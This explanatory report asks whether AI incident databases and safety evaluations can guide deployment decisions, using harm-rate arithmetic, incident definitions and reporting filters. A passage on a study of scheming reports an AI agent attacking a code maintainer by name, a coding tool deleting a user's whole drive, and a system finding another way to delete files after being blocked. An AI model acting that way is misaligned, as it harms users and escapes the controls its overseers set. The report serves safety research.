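# Can AI incident databases and safety evaluations inform deployment decisions?

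## What does a decision to deploy an AI system need to know?

AI incident databases and safety evaluations are two kinds of public evidence about whether an AI system is safe enough to use. An incident database collects accounts of past harm. The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a face-recognition system that led to an innocent person's arrest. A safety evaluation is a structured test of the system itself, such as a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses both to track how responsibly organisations build and use AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments already base important release decisions partly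 on evaluations.

Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system needs to know how much harm it will do in a particular setting over the coming months, and whether people would be better off without it. Incident records and test results don't forecast this. The records describe harm that happened somewhere else, often with an earlier version of the product, and the test results describe behaviour on questions the tester chose.

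### Who decides, and what they can see

Take a chatbot that answers questions from the public about symptoms and medicines. At least four parties may have to decide something about it.

The developer, the company that builds the underlying model, decides whether to release it and with what safeguards. It has the training records, the internal test results and, for its own products, the conversations. Some developers publish the policies behind these decisions. OpenAI (2026), for example, has a Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks and, since May 2026, a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The developer seldom sees what happens after a conversation ends, such as a user going to an emergency department after taking the wrong dose.

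A hospital or public agency that adopts the chatbot is a deployer, meaning it puts into use a system built on someone else's model. The hospital knows its own patients, and it may know how often its nurses' telephone line gives bad advice. Most of what it knows about the model comes from what the developer publishes. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report scores on shared capability tests, but most of the entries for shared safety and responsibility tests were blank. Developers run safety tests internally but rarely publish the results in a form that lets a buyer compare products. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on disclosure, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what companies disclose about their models' effects after release.

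Once the service is running, its operator (the hospital, or the developer itself) has to decide whether to expand, change or withdraw it. The operator has logs, complaints and a count of users, but it still misses some problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper adds that signs of harm are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers, so no single party can see them all.

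A regulator can permit, restrict or suspend a product, but it sees mainly what companies must file by law. It may also never get to decide. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) notes that, as of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder. People use general-purpose chatbots as health tools anyway, so for those users the developer's decision to release the chatbot was in effect a decision to deploy a medical product.

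Each of these parties decides about a particular setup that includes more than the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for linking evidence to authorisation, calls this a configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. Approving a model whose dosing advice goes through a pharmacist first is a different decision from approving the same model in a phone app, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

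Srivastava lists five possible outcomes of a deployment decision: deploy within stated limits, restrict, escalate to someone with more authority, remediate and retest, or stop. Restriction is easy to get wrong. For example, opening the chatbot to a single clinic reduces the number of people a dangerous answer can reach, but each patient there is as likely to receive one as before. When the evidence has not ruled out a severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava therefore requires decision-makers who choose restriction to name a working safeguard that blocks the route to that harm. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

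### From exposure to harm

All of these parties need to estimate harm. The estimate involves several steps, and any one of them can be badly wrong even when the others are right.

A deployment decision starts with exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur. For the chatbot, that might be every conversation in which someone asks how much of a medicine to take. Exposure could also be counted in people or single answers. Because the choice of unit changes the result, Mengesha and colleagues recommend fixing it with a question in a standard format. For the chatbot, the question could be "Among adults who ask the chatbot about a dose, how many take a harmful amount in a year?"

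Deployers also need to know the chance of failure, which is how often the chatbot recommends a dose that is unsafe for the person asking. They then need to know the chance that a failure causes harm, since the person may ignore the advice, read the packet, or mention it to a pharmacist. The opportunity to prevent harm in these ways depends heavily on what the system can do by itself. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system went wrong in 2012 and ran up losses faster than its staff could step in. A chatbot with permission to renew prescriptions leaves less time for a second opinion than one that only gives advice.

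The expected number of harmful events is the exposure times the chance of failure times the chance that a failure causes harm. Dividing that number by the exposure gives the harm rate, for example overdoses per conversation about dosing. The decision also has to account for severity, since a rash and a death are both harmful events. Srivastava points out that the expected loss, being an average, may be small while a severe outcome remains possible, and asks for a separate look at a bad but plausible case. For the chatbot, that could be a faulty update that makes it give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks until somebody notices.

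The last link is the comparator, or what would have happened without the system. Some people who ask the chatbot would otherwise have called a nurse, and others would have guessed. The harm that matters for the decision is the difference between the harm with the system and the harm without it. This difference can be negative, since a chatbot that sometimes errs may still do less harm than a phone line that nobody answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the final step as comparing the estimated risk with the risk the decision-maker will tolerate. Setting that tolerance requires a value judgement, even with better data.

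Some harm occurs without any failure, so a system can pass every test of correctness and still be dangerous. The chatbot may answer every question correctly and still lead people to put off seeing a doctor, or someone may deliberately ask it for a lethal dose. Srivastava and Sah assumed that harm requires a failure. Srivastava's later *R-BED* drops that assumption and counts intended behaviour and misuse as separate routes to harm.

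Tests and records of past harm bear on different links:

| Link | Question about the chatbot | What a test can supply | What a record of past harm can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How many people ask it about doses, and who are they? | Nothing, because the tester picks the questions | Very little; the operator's usage logs are the better source |
| Failure | How often is the advice unsafe? | A rate on the questions in the test | Proof that it has happened |
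| Harm after a failure | Does anyone act on the bad advice? | Trials with users, and tests of safeguards after a deliberate failure | Accounts of how the safeguards gave way |
| Severity | How serious are the injuries? | Expert ratings of how dangerous an answer is | Actual injuries and deaths |
| Comparator | How would the same people have fared without it? | A trial that includes a group without the chatbot | Nothing, unless the record covers the alternative as well |

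### What counts as an incident

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines it as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health; the running of critical infrastructure; human rights or other legal rights, such as labour and intellectual property rights; or property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm and harm from misuse both count. The definition would cover a man poisoning himself by following the chatbot's advice.

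The same paper defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, an engineer might discover that the chatbot confuses millilitres with milligrams in children's medicines before any child has swallowed the wrong amount. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a parent has measured out the wrong dose but a neighbour who is a nurse stops them from giving it. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards.

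The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition than the OECD. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part. The parent's near miss, which the OECD would call a hazard, therefore counts as an incident in the database. The harm need only be alleged, because the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether each claim is true. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The OECD's narrower definition is more useful for a deployment decision because it separates events that caused harm from those that could have.

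The database's editors also leave out some events. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a model's error does not normally qualify if it stays inside testing or private drafting and has no real consequence. An event usually does not qualify as near harm if the system's own safeguard caught the problem. These rules are sensible for an archive of harm, but they exclude the harmless failures needed to calculate how often a failure leads to harm, such as unsafe doses that a filter blocked or that nobody took.

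### Tests, and whether they measure the right thing

An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system. For example, a group of doctors might spend a week trying to get the chatbot to give dangerous advice. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that different systems face the same test. A list of medical questions with an answer key is one example.

Whether the score means anything depends on two properties that the field has borrowed from psychology and the social sciences. The first, construct validity, is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. If a benchmark is called "medical safety" but uses exam questions written in textbook language, a high score may show that the chatbot remembers textbooks. A hospital can learn little from that score about how the chatbot responds when a frightened person types half a sentence about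 chest pain. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked 56 benchmarks for construct validity by examining whether tests of the same thing ranked models alike and tests of different things did not.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour or harm in real use. The chatbot benchmark would have it if products with higher scores later gave fewer dangerous answers to actual patients. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats predictive success as one form of evidence for construct validity, but it deserves separate attention here because a decision-maker needs to know how the system will behave once deployed. There are good reasons to doubt that benchmark scores can forecast this. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) notes that a benchmark tests outputs in certain contexts, and a system may behave differently in others. Yu,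 Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, add that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

### Possibility, frequency and comparison

People use incident records and evaluations to show that a failure is possible, to estimate how often it happens, and to compare one system with another. Evidence that is excellent for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

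Showing that a failure is possible takes the least evidence. One well-documented case of the chatbot recommending a toxic dose is enough, however many users it has and however many other cases went unreported. A tester who gets the same answer can show this before anyone is harmed. Incident records are particularly valuable here because real use produces failures that no tester anticipated, as Sidhu and colleagues note. But Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records for a country or an industry is not evidence that it has had no incidents.

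Incident databases cannot show how often an AI system causes harm because they have no denominator, such as the total number of uses. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report harm, how widely they use the system, and how often each use does harm. They treat the count in public databases as a minimum for the true amount of harm. That minimum is only as reliable as the allegations it counts, which the AI Incident Database does not adjudicate. A test has a denominator, the number of questions asked, but the resulting rate applies to patients only if the test questions resemble theirs.

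Comparing two systems sometimes requires less information than measuring the harm from one. If the public reports the same share of the harm from two chatbots, we can compare them without knowing that share. In practice, a famous company attracts more reporters than an obscure one, and its product has more users, so Atherton and McGregor caution against reading incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every system the same questions. Whether the resulting ranking holds with patients again depends on the benchmark's predictive validity.

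The evidence needed depends on the deployment decision. An operator who learns that its chatbot can recommend a fatal dose may reasonably switch off dosing advice immediately, without knowing how often the failure occurs. Before extending the service to a whole country, the operator needs to know that frequency, because even a rare failure would happen regularly at that scale. A hospital choosing between two products, or between a chatbot and its own nurses, needs to know how the options compare for patients like its own.

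## How does a harmful event get into an AI incident database, and what stays out?

Most entries in the public AI incident databases begin as news stories. Before an editor or software can add an event, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and make it public. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the databases capture only a fraction of AI harms. That fraction depends heavily on the kind of harm.

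### The main databases

Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what to do with each one. The reports are mostly news articles, but also include academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most contributors send in an article after reading about an incident, rather than searching systematically. The database lists two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents, so its contents depend a good deal on what one editor finds.

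Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an editor asks five questions about a submission. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm? Was there actual harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essential facts? To judge causation, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For example, if hackers steal staff records from an AI company through an ordinary password flaw, the theft doesn't qualify.

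The database counts incidents. Each incident is a short summary of one event, and the editors attach every report about that event to it. A later lawsuit or recall is normally added as another report on the same incident. When the same system harms someone else in much the same way, the editors can file the new event as a "variant" of the old one. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the database in 2026. It held 6,173 reports as of May that year, according to the AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

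The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automated process. A commercial service called Event Registry scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and if most articles in a group receive a different label from the group's, the software changes the group's label to match. The OECD says this process finds about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and about 30 in another. It does not independently verify the stories.

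To catch duplicates, the software compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and uses a language model to decide whether to merge them. The software adds articles to an entry for only four days, so later coverage of the same event is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues report that the monitor contains 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

That is more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database holds, but they do not necessarily represent six times as many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The OECD aptly calls the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor". Its search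 page offers a choice of Arabic, English, French and German.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository indexes similar public reports by different methods, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Its name suggests a wider scope that includes controversies without injuries and algorithms that aren't AI.

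The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies entries from the AI Incident Database and collects no events of its own, so it has the same admission rules, unit of counting and gaps. The AI Incident Database has published an account of a similar tool, in which a language model classifies incidents and writes a short justification for each decision. The tool still misclassifies some incidents. A pattern that appears in both the MIT tracker and the AI Incident Database counts as only one piece of evidence, because both use the same entries. Even the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database probably share many sources.

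### Six filters between the harm and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe how an event gets into a database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Two invented cases show how differently these filters can work.

Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist in an American city. The cyclist knows about the injury (detection), and people suspect the software because the car had no driver (attribution). The car's sensors, the police and the hospital all create records (recording). Federal rules require the operator to report certain crashes, including those with cyclists, and a local newspaper is likely to cover the crash too (disclosure). A contributor or the OECD's software will probably find the story (capture). An injury from a specific crash fits every database's definition of an incident (scope).

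Suppose a company's hiring software marks down an applicant because she is a woman, and she gets a standard rejection email. Most applicants get one, so she has no reason to think anything went wrong. If she does suspect something, she can't tell whether the cause was the software, a recruiter or a stronger candidate. The employer may have deleted the software's score, and if it didn't, the people who can see the score have good reasons to say nothing. If she complains to a local tribunal, the complaint might never reach a journalist or a database contributor.

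The scope filter can exclude even excellent evidence of this harm. If a researcher obtained the employer's files and showed that the software marked down women across 100,000 applications, the study could be harder to get into the database than a news story about one rejected woman. Atherton and McGregor class a study as an "issue", which is separate from the incidents, if it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue because the database's definition of an incident requires an event.

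Some hiring cases do enter incident databases. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) discusses Amazon's recruiting tool, which ranked female applicants lower. The tool was secret until Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped it, and it is now Incident 37 in the AI Incident Database.

The rates in the following table are hypothetical. Each is the share of events that pass a filter among those that passed all the earlier ones. Multiplying the six rates gives the reporting probability (r), the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database.

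| Filter | What has to happen | Robotaxi crash | Biased hiring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can tell that harm occurred | 99% | 5% |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the AI system's part in it | 95% | 30% |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 98% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 90% | 10% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 80% | 50% |
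| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 95% | 80% |
| Reporting probability (r) | All six | 63% | 0.03% |

At these rates, 100 robotaxi crashes would produce 63 entries and 10,000 biased hiring scores would produce three. The biased scores would be 100 times as common as the crashes, but someone who looked only at the entries would think the crashes were 21 times as common as the biased scores.

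Better editing could not raise r much, because editors control only the last two filters. If they found and accepted every report about hiring, r would rise from 0.03% to 0.075%. Perfect detection would help more, but r would still reach only 0.6% because the other five filters would remain.

### What one entry stands for

A leak or a lawsuit may expose thousands of biased scores at once, and the database's editors would probably create a single entry for all of them. The funnel does not cover this case because it shows harmful events arriving one at a time.

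Paeth and colleagues met this problem repeatedly when they reviewed more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database. One entry covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many of the children went into foster care. Another entry, which adds just as much to a count of incidents, covers a Tesla whose driver-assistance system mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

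The Dutch case is hard to record in other ways too. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the algorithm became part of the decisions or when the harm to the families ended. They also saw a case for treating each family as a separate incident. For some entries, it is unclear whether any individual was harmed. One concerns an allegation that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues consider this a danger to society but are unsure whether the viewers were harmed.

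Mengesha and colleagues show that entries in an incident database can differ greatly in how many cases they cover. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six described individual cases, three reported on safety tests that had drawn harmful answers from chatbots, and three were general stories, including one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The language model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of them from two of the general stories.

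The cause of an incident is often uncertain as well. The editors work from public sources, which seldom describe the model or how the operator had set it up. Sometimes the operator doesn't know either, because its logs were incomplete or destroyed. Saying that an AI system caused a harm also means saying what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Aviation and cybersecurity investigators face similar uncertainty, so Paeth and colleagues see no reason to stop collecting incidents. They recommend recording the uncertainty openly. In one classification scheme used with the database, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, annotators mark each technical cause as known or potential. At the time of the review, they had classified 188 incidents this way, about a quarter of the total.

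### Harm to workers in two databases

Someone researching one kind of harm also has to find the relevant entries. In August 2024, Ledford searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for harm to workers, focusing on the United States.

The OECD monitor has listed workers as an affected group in 600 American entries since January 2023. It marked about 210 of these (35%) as future threats, meaning the harm had not happened yet, compared with 25% of all its entries. The label "workers" covered both people whose jobs AI had changed and people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure to deliver.

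The AI Incident Database had no label for effects on labour. Ledford searched the database's 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "worker death", read the results and judged that 57 incidents concerned the effects of AI on labour. The search terms varied widely in accuracy. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, compared with 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation".

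The totals of 600 and 57 can't be compared, because they cover different periods and use different definitions. Ledford concluded that neither database was detailed or reliable enough to support labour policy. The entries about workers in the OECD monitor were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and Ledford suspects that news coverage inflated that sector's share. The Hollywood strikes, for example, attracted many articles, regardless of how exposed the industry actually was to harm from AI. This explanation is plausible, but Ledford had no independent count of harm to workers to check it against.

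### Which harms the databases miss

Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to over-represent harm that is sudden, dramatic, new and plainly due to AI, particularly when the victims speak English and have the means to complain. A chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media is very likely to get in. Discrimination revealed in a court case has a moderate chance, as do incidents found only through an academic survey. Governments may keep incidents connected with terrorism out of the news.

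Slow, widely spread harm is the least likely to enter an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern.

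Deliberate misuse is also difficult to record because attackers don't announce what they are doing, and their failed attempts usually go unreported. Some harm is too private to report, such as a bad answer to someone who is thinking about suicide. Other harm, such as sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, has become so common that a population survey would measure it better than a list of cases. Journalists prefer what is new, so a type of failure could become more common while its share of the news shrinks. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is growing while coverage of others comes and goes or declines, but the harm itself may not have followed the same trends.

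### Collecting what users post

Researchers can avoid relying on news reports by collecting evidence that users publish themselves. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used this method in *Scheming in the wild* to look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the intentions of a system's users or developers. They expected journalists to miss most such cases because they tend to be technical and rarely cause deaths.

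The researchers collected posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, they had 698 incidents, or about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

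In the highest-scoring case, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking the volunteer by name. In another case, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on one of the user's drives, including years of photographs.

The total depends on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, meaning the evidence was clear but partial, minor or somewhat doubtful. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a cut-off of 7 only 30. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. The model's scores were therefore about as consistent as a person's,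 but faked screenshots may have misled both the model and the experts.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is good evidence that news-based collection misses technical failures. But part of the gap comes from differing definitions, because their study did not require incidents to involve harm. An agent that ignores an instruction and is stopped in time could count in their study but might not qualify for the database.

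The method also over-represents coding agents, because people who post about AI on X are disproportionately technology professionals. Systems used in hospitals or schools hardly appear. Confidentiality rules prevent many professionals from sharing what they see at work. It is often unclear whether a system was pursuing a goal of its own or had misunderstood its instructions, although the researchers told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

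Above all, users can only post about behaviour they have noticed, so they can't report what a system successfully conceals. Collecting posts removes the need for a journalist, but someone still has to notice the behaviour. It would not help the rejected job applicant, who never saw the software.

### Learning from single cases

These gaps matter less to people who want to know how a system failed so they can prevent a repeat. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats this as a main use of incident reports, along with checking whether safety measures work.

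The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation. Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the database credits part of the improvement to the industry examining its own failures. An investigator who finds that a badly designed bolt caused a crash can recommend a new design without knowing how many other bolts have cracked.

One user in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues had blocked an AI system from deleting files, and the system found another way to delete them. Any developer who relies on blocking a single command can learn from this incident, even if the user was unusual. Paeth and colleagues describe a feature of the AI Incident Database that helps people find such cases before they deploy a system. For example, a hospital planning to introduce a chatbot could search for systems with a similar purpose or technical weakness and read about what went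 wrong.

The comparison with aviation is limited because crash investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, while the editors of an incident database usually have only press articles. These may describe the harm in detail but barely mention the technical cause. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a product may change substantially while keeping its name, so a hospital that reads about a mistake a chatbot made in 2024 should test the current version with the same questions.

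## Do rising incident counts mean that AI systems are becoming more dangerous?

Recorded AI incidents are rising fast, but this doesn't show that AI systems are becoming more dangerous to use. The count would also rise if people used AI more, or if the databases captured a larger share of the harm. Researchers have estimated both harm and use for chatbot conversations about self-harm and for self-driving cars. In both cases, total harm appears to have grown between 2024 and 2025 while harm per use fell. The evidence is much stronger for cars than for chatbots.

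### The counts

Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual count stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's automated monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total, and its six-month average reached 326.

The growth continued in 2026. *AI Incident Roundup*, a series on the AI Incident Database's blog, listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 in the next roundup, 109 for February to April 2026, and 148 for May to July 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) contained about 17,048 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026, up from the 14,530 that Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in the year. Totals for past years also change as editors add older events, which may be why TechRound, a news site, reported 346 incidents for 2025 in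 the AI Incident Database rather than 362.

The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which is less alarming than the rising counts. This is weak evidence about safety, though, because the number of articles about AI is a poor guide to how much people use it.

The second measure is a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%. Stanford HAI stresses the first change as a sign that affected organisations had more incidents each, but the average rose only from about 4.1 to 4.2, if we take the middle of each range and count "ten or more" as ten.

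The survey is a useful check on the databases because it doesn't depend on journalists. However, it relies on business leaders knowing what went wrong in their own organisations, had no respondents in China, and misses most harm to people who use AI at home, such as teenagers talking to a chatbot.

### One editor's search in Kosovo

At least 15 of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Most describe AI-generated videos or images of politicians. Someone who sorted the new entries by country might conclude that Kosovo had a sudden, severe problem with political deepfakes.

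Atherton gives a different explanation. Reports of fake media around Kosovo's election prompted a closer look at the local press, and Atherton then looked for earlier cases that foreign journalists had ignored. The search made the database more complete, but it made Kosovo look unusual compared with countries where nobody had searched the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

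The same batch contains much older events. One entry concerns a woman Maryland police arrested in 2021 after a face-recognition match, and another concerns earthquake warnings Google's system failed to send in Turkey in February 2023. The number of entries added in a quarter therefore depends on both what happened in those months and what the editors worked on.

### Three factors behind one number

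The number of harmful events is the exposure (E) multiplied by the harm rate (h). Only some of those events pass the filters between a harm and a database entry. If each event has a reporting probability r, and the editors create one entry per event, the expected count is:

**recorded count = E × h × r**

Suppose people use an AI system a billion times in a year and one use in a million causes harm. That makes 1,000 harmful events. If 10% of them reach the database, it gains 100 entries. The next year it gains 200. Any of the following changes would produce that result:

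| What changed | Uses (E) | Harm rate (h) | Reporting probability (r) | Harmful events | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, for comparison | 1 billion | 1 per million | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Use doubled | 2 billion | 1 per million | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| The harm rate doubled | 1 billion | 2 per million | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Reporting doubled | 1 billion | 1 per million | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
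| Use tripled, the harm rate halved and reporting rose by a third | 3 billion | 0.5 per million | 13.3% | 1,500 | 200 |

In the last row, each use is half as dangerous as before, but the system harms 50% more people. Whether AI has become "more dangerous" depends on who is asking. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the system needs the harm rate, while a health ministry planning care for the injured needs the number of harmful events. Neither can get its figure from the database's count, which is the same in all four scenarios.

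The actual counts also can't show whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. If the use of AI tripled over that period, reported incidents per use fell to about half their earlier level (1.55 ÷ 3 = 0.52). AI systems may have become less harmful per use, people may have reported a smaller share of the harm, or some of both.

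Comparing incident counts from two years helps only if the probability that an incident is reported stayed the same, because it then cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this assumption when they argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals. The Kosovo search shows how easily that probability can change, since one editor's curiosity raised it for a whole country.

### Chatbots and self-harm

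To separate the factors, Mengesha and colleagues propose that an analyst write a question in their standard format, like the earlier one about doses, and then estimate exposure and harm separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate.

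The method then classifies the trend with one of four labels, or as "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak:

| | Exposure is rising | Exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure is rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure is falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Their main example concerns Americans who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

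The incident databases were of little help. Both had more matching entries for 2025 than for 2024, but many were the duplicates and general stories described earlier.

No company publishes the number of relevant conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it. They took the 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the United States, then used each company's share of web traffic to scale up the figure to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that percentage to every chatbot and every month gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

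To estimate harm, they multiplied the number of conversations each month by the share in which the chatbot responded badly. They took this share from OpenAI's tests of successive models: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave an estimate of about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
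| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 56% of its earlier level. (The paper inverts the division, writing it as 3/1.7, but correctly reports a fall.) The label is "mitigating" because exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, even though the number of bad conversations grew by 1.6 million.

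If these estimates are right, exposure tripled and the harm rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier value, so harms rose about 1.7 times. To produce the sixfold rise in the AI Incident Database, each harm would also have to be about 3.6 times as likely to be reported (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 ≈ 6). That figure is very rough because the first year had only two entries. But a rise in reporting is plausible, given how much attention journalists and lawyers paid to chatbots and suicide in 2025.

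Mengesha and colleagues also estimate how likely each label is to be correct. They assume that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They then draw random values within those margins many times, and harm per conversation falls in roughly 82% of the draws. Because the draws disagree about the direction, they shift some probability to "unclassifiable". The final probabilities are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

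These probabilities don't capture the real uncertainty, because the simulation treats harm and exposure as independent, whereas the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If they had overestimated the number of conversations by 50%, they would have overestimated harm by 50% too, and the ratio between them would be unchanged. The ratio therefore depends on the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests, not on user numbers, and the verdict is only as reliable as those tests.

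The estimate of 4 million bad conversations is probably much too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI also counted any response that did not fully meet its guidelines as an error, even if the response discouraged suicide.

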